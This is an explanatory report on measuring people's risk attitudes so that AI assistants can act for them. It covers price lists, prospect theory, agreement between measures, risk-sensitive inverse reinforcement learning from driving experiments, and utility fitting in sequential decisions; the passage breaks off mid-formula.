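People hardly changed their answers when the high stakes were hypothetical. Of the 93 people who answered both the hypothetical and real versions at 20 times the stakes, 44 were more cautious with real money, 7 were less cautious and 42 made the same number of safe choices in both. Practice is unlikely to explain the difference, even though everyone answered the hypothetical list first, because the average number of safe choices fell back to about its original level when low stakes returned. An assistant that calibrates itself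 with hypothetical questions will probably underestimate how cautious its owner is about large sums.

### Other ways to find out

Price lists are tiring, and people may be drawn to the middle or the end of a list. Researchers can instead show one random pair of gambles at a time. This makes each choice easy, but researchers can no longer read a person's attitude to risk from a single switching point, so they have to fit a statistical model to many choices.

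A single question can also cover a range of attitudes. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe one from a German survey by Dohmen and colleagues. Respondents imagine winning 100,000 euros and say how much they would put into an asset equally likely to double or halve, in steps of 20,000. For α of at least 0.5, each euro invested has a CVaR gain of 1 − 0.75/α. Someone who applies CVaR to the winnings should therefore invest everything if α is above 0.75 and nothing if it is below. An answer of 40,000 fits only α = 0.75, and the same problem applies to other distortion functions. Expected utility can explain the answer, since someone with r = 1 would be indifferent between investing 40,000 and 60,000.

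Dohmen and colleagues also asked about 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their answers were related to smoking, traffic offences, occupation and migration. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that such self-reports predicted risk-taking in experiments with real payoffs.

Finally, an investment assistant could study its owner's trading history. These decisions had real consequences and are the same kind the assistant will make. However, the history may not show which alternatives the owner noticed and rejected. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* that records of behaviour also reflect opportunity, because owning a car gives a person more chances to drive dangerously.

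### Prospect theory

All these instruments need a model that turns answers into predictions, and the model may be the weak point. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, is the main alternative to expected utility. It assumes that people judge gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of total wealth. The value of a change x is

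v(x) = x^θ for a gain, and −λ(−x)^θ for a loss

A λ above 1 means that losses count for more than equal gains, which is called loss aversion. People also replace each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is below 1, w overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. If a gamble has several gains or several losses, the 1992 version applies w to cumulative probabilities, much as a distortion function does. Tversky and Kahneman estimated median values from the choices of 25 graduate students: θ = 0.88, λ = 2.25, and γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

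With these numbers, the 0.9 chance of winning 20 gets a weight of 0.71, and the 0.1 chance of losing 40 gets a weight of 0.17. The gamble is worth

0.71 × 20^0.88 − 0.17 × 2.25 × 40^0.88 ≈ 0.1

so this person barely prefers it to nothing, although its mean is 14. An agent with α = 0.3 would value it at exactly 0. But the same person would give up a sure 37 for a 1 per cent chance of winning 1,000, and would pay 26 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000. Each of these chances is worth 10 on average. No α can explain the first choice, because CVaR never values a gamble above its mean. Many people do buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

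Large studies confirm the general pattern better than the exact numbers. In 2020, Ruggeri and colleagues asked 4,098 people in 19 countries the 1979 questions and replicated the results for 94 per cent of them, though some effects were weaker. A later meta-analysis of 607 estimates by Brown and colleagues found an average λ of about 1.96. But in *Divergence and Convergence of Risky Decision Making Across Prospective Gains and Losses* (2015), about 100 participants were risk-averse for gains on average but close to neutral for losses, where prospect theory often predicts risk-seeking. Clatterbuck and colleagues find no consensus on which theory describes people best, and point to evidence that different people follow different theories even in the same task.

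### Do the measures agree?

An average pattern doesn't show whether a particular person is consistent. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues tested this in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017). They had 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin spend a day completing 39 measures. Of these, 22 were self-reports of attitudes, eight were self-reports of habits such as smoking and gambling, and nine came from behavioural tasks such as choosing lotteries or inflating a virtual balloon that might burst. Six months later, 109 participants repeated the tests.

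Bagaïni and colleagues provide the largest recent check, combining data on 358 measures from 579,114 people in 33 long-running studies. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. In the first three rows, the figures for Frey and colleagues are correlations over six months, while those for Bagaïni and colleagues are estimates of the share of the differences between people that is not random error.

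| Comparison | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of self-reported attitudes | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Stability of self-reported habits | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Stability of behavioural tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| One attitude measure with another | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| One habit measure with another | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| One behavioural task with another | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Attitude measure with behavioural task | 0.06 | about 0.1 or less |

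Frey and colleagues found a general factor of risk preference that was very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between scores six months apart. It explained much of what the self-reports had in common, but almost none of the variation in the behavioural tasks.

The same person can also count as cautious on one behavioural task and risk-seeking on another. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, compared six tasks in the same sample of 1,507 people. The share of participants who counted as risk-seeking ranged from 0 per cent in the balloon task to 79 per cent in a card game. Only 13 per cent were risk-averse in all six tasks, compared with the 9 per cent expected by chance. The highest correlation between tasks was 0.34, between Holt and Laury's list and another set of price lists. At that correlation, if scores are roughly normal, someone in the more cautious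 half on one task has about a 61 per cent chance of being in the more cautious half on the other.

A person might choose differently in different tasks even with the same underlying loss aversion. Pedroni and colleagues tested this by fitting prospect theory to three of the tasks. The median λ was 1.64 in the price lists and 1.36 in a set of adaptive lotteries, but only 0.43 in the card game, where losses counted for less than half as much as gains. The rank correlations between people's parameters in different tasks were 0.12 at most. On average, prospect theory was the best model for 57 per cent of people in each task, but it was the best in all three tasks for only 17 per cent.

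### Coarse classes instead of a fitted number

Based on this kind of evidence, Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against fitting a precise risk parameter to choices between hypothetical lotteries, which they consider less trustworthy than records of behaviour or self-reports. In their account, the data an assistant needs depends on how it is trained. An assistant that imitates its owner needs records of behaviour, and one that follows written instructions can use self-reports. Preference modelling, which learns a reward function from comparisons, would typically use the hypothetical lottery choices.

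Clatterbuck and colleagues propose starting with the 0-to-10 question and sorting users into five classes. In their illustration, the assistant plans to reach the airport six hours before an international flight for a user who answers 0 or 1, four hours for 2 or 3, three for 4 to 6, two for 7 or 8, and one for 9 or 10. It can then learn from the user's choices and feedback, but only within one domain, so a preference for tight flight connections doesn't affect how it manages the user's pension. The researchers predict that matching users to predefined classes may work better than learning alone, and they call for more research on this approach.

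The proposal's main weakness is that a self-report has no unit. An answer of 4 doesn't determine whether α should be 0.5 or 0.7, and the airport times are illustrative. A developer could match ranks, giving the person at the 30th percentile of self-reported caution the α at the 30th percentile of price-list results. This would reproduce the spread of attitudes in the population. But self-reports and task results correlate at 0.1 or less, so each person's assigned α would be only weakly related to their own choices.

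Self-reports may also agree with one another partly because they share a format. Frey and colleagues doubt that such bias explains all the agreement and cite research on impulsivity, a related trait. In that research, self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with the judgements of people who knew the participants, compared with only about 0.1 for behavioural tasks. This supports self-reports as a measure of general character, but does not show that they can set α for a specific gamble.

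### How much of the disagreement is noise?

A defender of lottery choices can reply that people make mistakes, and that a good model allows for them. Holt and Laury assume that a person with utilities U_A and U_B for the two options chooses A with probability

U_A^(1/μ) / (U_A^(1/μ) + U_B^(1/μ))

A person almost always picks the better option when μ is close to 0, and chooses at random when μ is very large. Holt and Laury estimated μ at 0.134. At that level, someone with r = 0.5 picks A in row six only 57 per cent of the time, even though A is better for them. One answer near the switching point is therefore weak evidence of a person's attitude to risk, and researchers need many answers to separate caution from noise.

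Noise also lowers the correlation between two measures of the same trait. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

For two average tasks in Bagaïni and colleagues' data, this gives 0.20/0.25 = 0.8, so noise could explain most of their disagreement. For an attitude measure and a task that correlate at 0.1, it gives only about 0.26. Frey and colleagues' averages give 0.17 for two tasks. These figures are rough because they are based on averages, and individual measures differ widely. The two task results may differ so much because the tasks in the meta-analysis were mainly about investment, gambling and insurance, while those in Frey and colleagues' study also included balloons and traffic.

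Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately for unreliability, and the gap between tasks and self-reports remained. They warn that the correction exaggerates agreement when reliability is low. Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in agreement between pairs of measures. This suggests that choosing more reliable measures would not by itself make them agree.

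More questions can reduce random error. If one task has a reliability of 0.25, four equally good tasks that measure the same thing have a combined reliability of 0.57. But when Frey and colleagues combined several lottery tasks into one factor, the factor was not much more stable than the individual tasks. Skill with numbers can also affect the results. *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* (Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig, 2023) found that people with better working memory or numeracy report slightly more tolerance of risk. In behavioural tasks, the average correlation between these abilities and risk tolerance is zero, but it varies widely with the design of the task.

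### One parameter per person

Many methods for inferring risk attitudes assume that each person has a single, stable parameter. Suppose the average α on a price list is 0.8 and one owner scores 0.4. If the list has a reliability of 0.25, the best simple estimate of the owner's usual α on that list is only a quarter of the way from the average to their score, at 0.7. The example gamble is worth 5 at α = 0.4 and 11.4 at α = 0.7, so a machine that uses the raw score refuses it in favour of a sure 10, while one that adjusts for noise accepts it. If the machine will face a different kind of decision, and the two kinds correlate at only 0.08, the estimate rises to 0.77, which is close to what it would be without the owner's answers.

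A better model would give each person a general level of risk tolerance and let it vary between domains. Dohmen and colleagues found that one common component explained about 60 per cent of the variation in self-reported attitudes across areas such as driving, health and finance, which leaves room for substantial differences between areas. The evidence should also come from decisions like those the machine will make. For an assistant that trades shares, the owner's past trades are probably more useful than questions about dice, if the record shows what else the owner could have bought.

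## How can the weight a person gives to bad outcomes be recovered from demonstrations?

A self-driving car could learn how cautious its owner is by watching the owner drive. But drivers don't know the exact odds that the car in front will brake, so the method has to allow for people who act on a rough estimate.

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to infer from demonstrations how much weight a person gives to bad outcomes, and *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extended it. Both papers assume that the person judges each action by a coherent risk measure. They try to recover the measure's risk envelope, which is the set of distributions from which the person takes the worst case.

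Both studies use the Ellsberg paradox to motivate the envelope. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. When offered $10 for drawing a red ball, most people choose the urn with the known mix, and they choose it again when the prize is for black. An envelope can explain both choices, which no single belief about the unknown urn can do. If a person thinks the share of red could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, a draw from the unknown urn is worth $3 in the worst case for either colour, while a draw from the known urn is worth $5.

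### How one choice shrinks the envelope

With three possible outcomes, every set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty of one outcome. A risk-neutral person who is sure of the odds has an envelope consisting of a single point, while the envelope of someone who always plans for the worst is the whole triangle. For CVaR, the envelope is the part of the triangle where no probability exceeds 1/α times its stated value. The algorithm starts with the whole triangle and removes the parts that a person's choices rule out.

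Suppose a driver picks a gap behind a leading car that may brake, hold its speed or accelerate. The ideal gaps for these cases are 7, 3 and 1 car lengths, and the cost is the squared difference from the ideal. The driver believes the probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 and applies CVaR at α = 0.5, so the envelope allows braking up to 0.8 and acceleration up to 0.2. The best gap for this driver is 5, compared with 4.4 for a risk-neutral driver with the same beliefs. An observer who knows the costs, but not the beliefs or α, can reason as follows:

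1. At a gap of 5, the three costs are 4, 4 and 16.
2. If 5 is the best choice, the envelope must contain a worst-case distribution under which neither a slightly larger nor a slightly smaller gap would help. With squared costs, the average ideal gap under that distribution must be 5.
3. Of all the distributions with an average of 5, the costliest gives braking 2/3 and acceleration 1/3, for an expected cost of 8. The driver's worst case therefore costs at most 8.
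4. No distribution in the envelope can cost more than the worst case, so the observer discards all those with an expected cost above 8. This removes every distribution in which acceleration has a probability above 1/3.

In general, if g(u*) is the list of costs at the observed action u*, the observer computes

τ′ = max g(u*)·v, over distributions v that make u* optimal

and keeps only the distributions q with g(u*)·q ≤ τ′. The maximisation is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. Each choice removes everything on one side of a straight line, or of a flat surface when there are more than three outcomes.

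The cut in the example is valid but loose, since the true limit on the probability given to acceleration is 0.2. A choice in a different situation can tighten it. If the ideal gap behind a steady leader were 6 instead of 3, the driver would leave a gap of 5.8. The resulting cut caps the probability of acceleration at a value between 0.20 and 0.25, depending on how the remaining probability is divided. Some choices rule out no distributions. If the ideal gap were 7 for braking and 1 for both other cases, the driver would leave a gap of 4, and all three costs would be 9.

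To predict new choices, the observer treats the remaining set as the envelope. If the person always chooses optimally, this set is never smaller than the true envelope, so with little data the observer overestimates the person's doubt. Singh and colleagues prove that predictions become exact with infinitely many optimal choices in situations that densely cover the range of interest, provided that costs are strictly convex and meet some technical conditions. The theorem does not guarantee that the final set equals the true envelope. In a simulation with three outcomes, the set came close to the true envelope after about 20 choices.

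### When the costs are unknown too

An observer may not know how much a driver minds being too close compared with being too far behind. Singh and colleagues describe the cost as a weighted sum of features, with unknown weights that add up to 1. The optimality conditions contain products of weights and probabilities. A linear program can't include these products, so Singh and colleagues treat each one as a separate unknown.

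Suppose two outcomes have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and two features have weights 0.75 and 0.25.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Outcome 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

The row sums recover the probabilities and the column sums recover the weights. But the linear program doesn't require each of the four entries to be the product of a probability and a weight. It also allows 0.60 and 0 in the first row and 0.15 and 0.25 in the second, which have the same sums but describe someone whose priorities depend on the outcome. Singh and colleagues therefore check whether the entries are close to true products and whether the estimated weights agree with one another. In a simulation with 200 choices, the estimates clustered near the true weights. More generally, real behaviour may still fit several combinations of costs and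 risk attitudes.

### Before and after the leader moves

Driving is a series of decisions, so Majumdar and colleagues divide it into two repeating phases. In the "prepare" phase, the driver positions the car for whatever the leader may do next. In the "react" phase, the driver sees the leader's manoeuvre and responds.

The observer sees the driver react to only one manoeuvre, but needs the costs of all of them to make a cut. The model has no uncertainty in the react phase, because the driver already knows what the leader did and doesn't yet consider the next manoeuvre. Majumdar and colleagues can therefore estimate the cost weights from the reactions alone, using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. They use these weights to compute how the driver would have reacted to the other manoeuvres, then use the driver's preparation to make the cut.

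Singh and colleagues let the driver plan two manoeuvres ahead and apply the same envelope at each, which is a nested risk measure. The unseen reactions then also depend on the unknown envelope, and the problem is no longer a linear program. Instead of making cuts, they fix the directions of the envelope's sides in advance and estimate how far inward each side lies. They assume that the driver chooses a trajectory u with probability

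Pr(u) ∝ exp(−β τ(u))

where τ(u) is its risk-adjusted cost. Here β measures how consistently the driver picks the best trajectory and has nothing to do with entropic risk. The algorithm searches for the envelope and cost weights that make the observed driving most probable.

Singh and colleagues call this approach semi-parametric because it fixes the directions of the sides but not a particular risk measure such as CVaR. In their driving study, the envelope had eight sides, an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each of four manoeuvres. It could represent a belief that the probability of braking is between 0.5 and 0.85, but not a belief that braking is at least twice as likely as acceleration.

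Looking further ahead would take much more computation. The modelled driver chooses among 15 trajectories for the first stage and 5 for the second, with four possible manoeuvres at each stage, which makes 1,200 combinations. A third stage like the second would make 24,000.

### Two driving games

Each team tested its method on ten people, who had to follow an erratic leader as closely as possible without hitting or overtaking it. The participants knew which manoeuvres the leader could make and how often it would make one, but not how likely each manoeuvre was.

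| | Majumdar and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Joystick | Steering wheel and pedals |
| Time between manoeuvres | 2 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Possible manoeuvres | 5 | 4 |
| Probability that the leader slows | 2.5% | 30% |
| Training data per person | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Test segments per person | 30 | 51 |

In the joystick game, a score bar rewarded staying close and a timer counted down to the next manoeuvre. After practising, each participant drove for two minutes. Majumdar and colleagues fitted the model to one minute of this driving and tested it on the other. Some participants dropped well back just before each manoeuvre and then closed the gap, while others stayed close throughout. In the second game, which used a commercial driving simulator, Singh and colleagues trained the model on one phase of driving and tested it on the next.

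Both teams compared their method with a risk-neutral model that minimised expected cost using the true probabilities. The table shows the error in predicting the distance behind the leader in the joystick game, so lower figures are better. Each figure combines the errors within each two-second segment and then averages across segments.

| Participant | Risk-neutral model | Risk-sensitive model | Change in error |
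|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 6.7 | −26% |
| 2 | 9.7 | 8.5 | −12% |
| 3 | 7.4 | 6.3 | −15% |
| 4 | 5.8 | 5.2 | −10% |
| 5 | 6.1 | 5.8 | −5% |
| 6 | 2.7 | 2.6 | −4% |
| 7 | 4.1 | 4.0 | −2% |
| 8 | 3.4 | 3.9 | +15% |
| 9 | 5.6 | 11.6 | +107% |
| 10 | 5.7 | 3.9 | −32% |

The risk-sensitive model did better for eight of the ten people. For participant 1, who was highly cautious, the typical error at any instant fell from about 2 to 1.5 metres. The model did slightly worse for participant 8, whose driving was risk-neutral.

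The error for participant 9 more than doubled. The inferred envelope covered almost every possible distribution, so the model predicted the behaviour of someone who plans for nearly anything. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that this person needed more training data. The average errors over all ten people were almost equal, at 5.9 and 6.0, but without participant 9 they were 5.2 and 6.0. The leader also slowed so rarely that a random minute of driving had a 47 per cent chance of containing no slowdown.

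In the second game, the risk-sensitive model predicted distance better for all ten people, by 2.6 to 22.0 per cent, with an average of 10.6 per cent. It predicted relative speed better for nine of the ten. This result is more convincing, although every participant faced the same single test sequence.

### Caution or mistaken odds?

Singh and colleagues describe three of their participants in detail.

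| Participant | Driving style | Inferred envelope | Improvement in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stays about six car lengths behind | Braking likely, acceleration unlikely | 22.0% |
| 5 | Often brakes early | Braking very unlikely, wide range for acceleration | 13.3% |
| 4 | Stays about three car lengths behind | Narrow, with no clear bias | 2.6% |

For participant 2, the inferred probability of braking ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85, although the true value was 0.3. CVaR applied to the true probabilities can't produce this range at any α, because its envelope always contains the true distribution. A driver who believed that the leader would brake with probability 0.63 and applied CVaR at α = 0.74 would produce this range. Participant 2 may therefore have been only mildly cautious but have greatly overestimated the chance of braking.

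This affects the comparison with the risk-neutral model, which had to use probabilities that the participants never saw. Neither team tested a risk-neutral model with fitted beliefs about those probabilities, which might have achieved much of the same improvement. The results therefore show that people didn't minimise expected cost under the true probabilities, but not how much of the difference came from caution.

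The distinction also matters to a designer. To predict how participant 2 will drive, a car can use the whole envelope, including any mistaken beliefs it reflects. But a car that drives on participant 2's behalf and has the true odds should copy only the caution, which can't be separated from the mistaken beliefs using the envelope alone.

Leaving out risk can also distort the estimated costs. For participant 5, the risk-neutral model gave 2.5 times as much weight to getting too close as the risk-sensitive model did, and about a third as much to falling behind. For participant 2, Singh and colleagues call the two sets of weights extremely similar and argue that changing the costs can't replace a risk measure, but the weight on getting too close differed by a factor of two.

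The risk-sensitive model was most useful when the cars were close. In one such moment, it gave a probability of about 0.89 to braking, which is what participant 2 then did, while the risk-neutral model favoured closing the gap further. The risk-sensitive model's worst errors for this participant came when the cars were five or six lengths apart and a mistake mattered less.

### What happens when people don't fit the model

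The cutting method assumes that every choice is optimal, so a single mistake can permanently rule out a person's actual belief. Suppose the driver in the earlier example accidentally leaves a gap of 6 instead of 5. The resulting cut removes every distribution in which braking has a probability below 0.5, including the driver's actual belief of 0.4. Later choices can't restore it, because they can only remove more distributions. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that, for the same reason, their method would still classify someone as risk-averse if they became risk-neutral partway through the demonstrations. The likelihood version tolerates occasional mistakes, but it no longer guarantees that the estimate contains the true envelope or that predictions eventually become exact.

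People also have to know what each manoeuvre would do. Participant 1 in the joystick game dropped back further than the model predicted, perhaps because they had rarely seen the leader slow down and overestimated how much it would slow. Majumdar and colleagues suggest adding an imaginary slower speed to the list of manoeuvres, but the researcher would then have to guess what the driver imagines.

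The games were simpler than real traffic in other ways. The leader had only a few manoeuvres and did not react to the participant, while real drivers respond to each other. Majumdar and colleagues expect that without the countdown, cautious people might keep a large constant gap instead of dropping back at the right moment. Both teams also chose the cost features by hand.

Coherent risk measures also can't represent someone who enjoys risk for its own sake. Suppose a person would rather bet $10 on heads than not bet, and would also rather bet $10 on tails than not bet. The bet on heads beats not betting in the worst case only if every distribution in the envelope gives heads a probability above 0.5. The bet on tails does so only if every distribution gives heads a probability below 0.5, so no envelope can represent both preferences.

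A coherent risk measure also cannot represent loss aversion, because adding the same amount to every outcome never changes how it ranks the options. A loss-averse person may choose differently if the added amount turns losses into gains. Multiplying every outcome by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking either, but Holt and Laury's participants became more cautious as real stakes rose.

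### What other methods relax

Some methods do not assume that caution is independent of the stakes. Li (2016), in *Inverse Optimization of Convex Risk Functions*, had already shown how to infer a risk measure from past decisions, such as investment portfolios, without this assumption. Li's method starts from a reference risk measure and changes it as little as possible to explain the decisions, so someone with few recorded choices is assigned a risk measure close to the reference instead of an extremely cautious one. But it still assumes that people prefer to diversify, which rules out risk-seeking. Ratliff and Mazumdar's *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) instead fits value functions similar to those of prospect theory.

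Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in simulations that the original method often learned quickly, but some runs were slow because many choices were uninformative and their cuts removed nothing new. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they let the leading car select manoeuvres likely to produce more informative choices.

They keep the assumption that a person's envelope never changes, although they note that people adapt to what they see. Their own participants tended to change driving style between runs to try to do better. One participant, whom they call risk-seeking, kept driving fast while closing in on the leader for about four seconds. In their model, this means the participant believed the leader was unlikely to brake. This may be true, but the model cannot represent a driver who expected braking and took the chance anyway.

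Cheng and colleagues allow unknown costs, an unknown discount factor, and risk measures that are weighted averages of CVaR over many levels, in problems with no fixed end. But they assume that the true combination of costs, discount factor, and risk measure is on a finite list of candidates, and that the observer can design the situations the person faces. They tested the method on simulated agents, not people. In 2023 they described the identifiability of coherent risk measures in inverse reinforcement learning as largely unresolved.

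## How are loss aversion and curved utility recovered from sequential behaviour?

A risk envelope cannot represent loss aversion or a curved utility function, but researchers can fit either one to people's choices from a list of gambles fairly easily. Fitting them to a sequence of actions is harder, because each action affects later rewards and researchers have to decide what counts as a loss and which sum of money the utility applies to.

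Some methods apply the utility curve to each prediction error, and others apply it to the episode's total reward. Distributional inverse reinforcement learning takes the person's risk attitude as given and infers how variable the rewards are.

### Learning from distorted surprises

Q-learning, a standard learning rule, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows action a in state s. After each step, the agent computes the temporal-difference error

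δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. A positive δ means that the step went better than the agent expected. Ordinary Q-learning then moves the estimate by a small fraction of δ. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, first apply a utility function u to δ, so that good and bad surprises can have different effects.

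One simple choice, which Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed in 2002, multiplies good surprises by 1 − κ and bad ones by 1 + κ. Suppose κ = 0.5 and the agent currently values the earlier gamble (20 with probability 0.9, otherwise −40) at 10. A win is a surprise of 10, which counts as 5, and a loss is a surprise of −50, which counts as −75. The average is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 75 = −3, so the estimate tends to fall. It settles at the value m for which the distorted surprises average zero:

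E[u(X − m)] = 0

This value is 5 for κ = 0.5 and 14 for κ = 0. The agent prefers a sure 10 once κ exceeds 2/7, where a bad surprise counts 1.8 times as much as an equally large good one. An exponential u gives the entropic risk instead.

The agent does not need to know the probabilities, because more common outcomes cause more updates. In a task with many steps, it applies the same rule to the value of each next state, so the result is a nested measure that depends on how finely the model divides time.

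Distorting surprises also distorts probabilities. Suppose a bet pays 1 or −1, and u squares each surprise (keeping its sign) and then halves the good ones. The agent then values the bet as if a 10 per cent chance of winning were 19 per cent and a 90 per cent chance were 68 per cent. This resembles prospect theory's weighting of gains, but u is convex for good surprises and concave for bad ones, the reverse of prospect theory's value function. If u instead has the shape of that value function, taking the square root of each surprise's size (keeping its sign) and then multiplying the bad ones by 1.5, 10 per cent becomes 0.5 per cent and 90 per cent becomes 97 per cent. Shen and colleagues match this second pattern to prospect theory's weighting of losses, but Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates overweight small probabilities for losses too.

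A loss here also means a result worse than the agent expected, whereas in prospect theory it usually means a fall below what the person has now. The agent's expectations adjust as it learns. With the square-root version of u, an even chance of 0 or 20 is worth 6.2, and an even chance of −20 or 0 is worth −13.8. Both values are about 3.8 below the mean, so an agent that has finished learning is equally cautious about gains and losses. Prospect theory often predicts risk-seeking in the second case. As with a coherent risk measure, adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change the agent's caution. A fitted κ therefore measures sensitivity to disappointment, which may differ from loss aversion measured with a price list.

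Shen and colleagues tested the model on people who made a series of investment decisions during brain scans. The risk-sensitive version fitted the choices significantly better than ordinary Q-learning, and they found the fitted behaviour consistent with prospect theory. The distorted errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward learning. The risk-sensitive Q-values correlated with activity in the striatum, cingulate cortex and insula, while standard Q-values did not. These results are good evidence that a distorted error describes people better than a plain one, but weaker evidence for a particular curve. An earlier study by Niv and colleagues also linked brain activity to errors distorted by the simple κ rule.

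### Fitting the curve to observed actions

To fit their model, Shen and colleagues sampled possible parameter values and kept those that best explained the choices. In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar replace this search with a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to improve the fit. Their main utility for surprises is

v(δ) = k₊δ^ζ₊ if δ is positive, and −k₋(−δ)^ζ₋ otherwise

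The k parameters set the weight on good and bad surprises, and the ζ parameters set the curvature. The observer knows the rewards and the transition probabilities. The method assumes that the person chooses action a in state s with probability

π(a|s) = exp(cQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(cQ(s, a′))

where the sum is over all available actions and c measures how consistently the person picks the best one. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions:

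ℓ = −Σ w(s, a) ln π(a|s)

Here w(s, a) is the share of the data in which the person was in state s and took action a. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the actions the person took.

The difficulty is that changing a parameter changes every Q-value, and the Q-values depend on one another. The algorithm deals with this in three steps, which it repeats until the loss stops falling:

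1. Compute the Q-values for the current parameters by applying the distorted update until they settle.
2. Compute φ(s, a), the rate at which each settled Q-value changes with each parameter θ.
3. Use φ to find the gradient of the loss, and adjust the parameters.

The second step works because the distorted surprises must still average zero after a small change in θ. Differentiating that condition gives

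E[∂v/∂θ + v′(δ)(γφ(s′, a*) − φ(s, a))] = 0

where a* is the best action in the next state. The first term is the direct effect of the parameter on each surprise, and the rest is the shift in the Q-values that cancels it. Like the Q-values, φ can be found by repeated updating, and Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that this works for almost all parameter values.

The gamble has no next state, so the calculation is short. At κ = 0, the surprises are 6 and −54, and φ is −(0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 54) = −10.8, so raising κ by 0.01 lowers the gamble's value by about 0.11. Suppose c = 0.25 and a person takes the gamble over a sure 10 only 27 per cent of the time. A risk-neutral model predicts 73 per cent, so the algorithm raises κ until the gamble is worth 6, at κ = 0.47. If the observer had assumed c = 0.125, the same behaviour would have given κ = 0.59. In their experiments, Ratliff and Mazumdar fix c at 4 and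 the discount factor at 0.95 for both the simulated agents and the fitted model, so the tests don't show what happens when the observer assumes the wrong values.

When ζ is below 1, the slope of v is infinite at zero, which makes the gradient unreliable. Ratliff and Mazumdar therefore add a small constant ε to the size of each surprise before applying the power, then subtract the resulting offset. This keeps the general shape of v but makes its slope finite. The loss can also have several local minima, so in the grid-world tests they start from five random sets of parameters and keep the best result.

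### A grid and a taxi fare

In the first experiment, a simulated agent crossed a grid where some squares gave a reward of 0.1, others gave −0.1, and end squares gave 1 or −1. Each move went in the intended direction 93 per cent of the time. Agents with different parameters took five typical routes, and the algorithm learned from 1,000 recorded runs of each agent.

Ratliff and Mazumdar measured error as half the total difference between the true and predicted action probabilities, averaged over all squares. The error was between 0.015 and 0.047 for the original prospect function, between 0.010 and 0.013 for the smoothed version, and at most about 0.002 for the entropic function, which has only one parameter. In another test with entropic agents, the error scaled roughly as the number of runs to the power −0.54, so quadrupling the runs approximately halved the error.

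A more realistic test fitted the wrong kind of function to a loss-averse agent. The agent used a prospect function, and the algorithm learned from 10,000 runs. A fitted entropic function had an error of 0.054, compared with 0.015 for a fitted prospect function, but both correctly predicted the agent's most likely route. An observer who checked only the route would not notice that the entropic model did not capture the difference between gains and losses. The errors reported for the prospect functions also concern behaviour, so they don't show that the algorithm recovered the original k and ζ values.

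The second experiment concerns a passenger in Washington, D.C., at 5 a.m., who can take a ride now or wait for a better price. The base fares, travel times and changes in the surge multiplier, which raises prices when demand is high, came from real data. The multiplier stayed in the same band from one three-minute interval to the next 88 per cent of the time when it was in its lowest band and 55 per cent of the time when it was in its highest.

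Ratliff and Mazumdar used real prices but simulated the passengers, so the experiment provides no evidence about how actual passengers behave. They chose the passengers' attitudes to risk, the cost of waiting, and a satisfaction level that falls steadily until the passenger has to take the ride. The algorithm reproduced the simulated choices closely, with average errors between 0.006 and 0.013 for prospect functions. More loss-averse passengers were more likely to ride immediately. The effect of curvature is less clear, because the text says that more risk-averse passengers ride more often but a figure caption says the opposite.

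### Counting what the person has already earned

All these agents choose based only on their current state, so in a given state they would make the same choice whether they had just won €1,000 or nothing. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that people often don't behave like this. In their example, a person chooses between a sure €50 and a risky option that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, but the risky option if they already have €1,000.

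A utility function over the total return can explain this. Suppose the risky option pays out half the time and utility is the square root of the total. With no prior earnings, the safe option has an expected utility of √50 = 7.07 and the risky one 0.5 × √150 = 6.12. With €1,000 already earned, the values are 32.40 and 32.77, so the risky option becomes the better choice. The switch happens at earnings of only €6.25. With an exponential utility, the choice would never switch, because it wouldn't depend on money already earned.

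The person in this model chooses the policy that maximises

E[U(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_H)]

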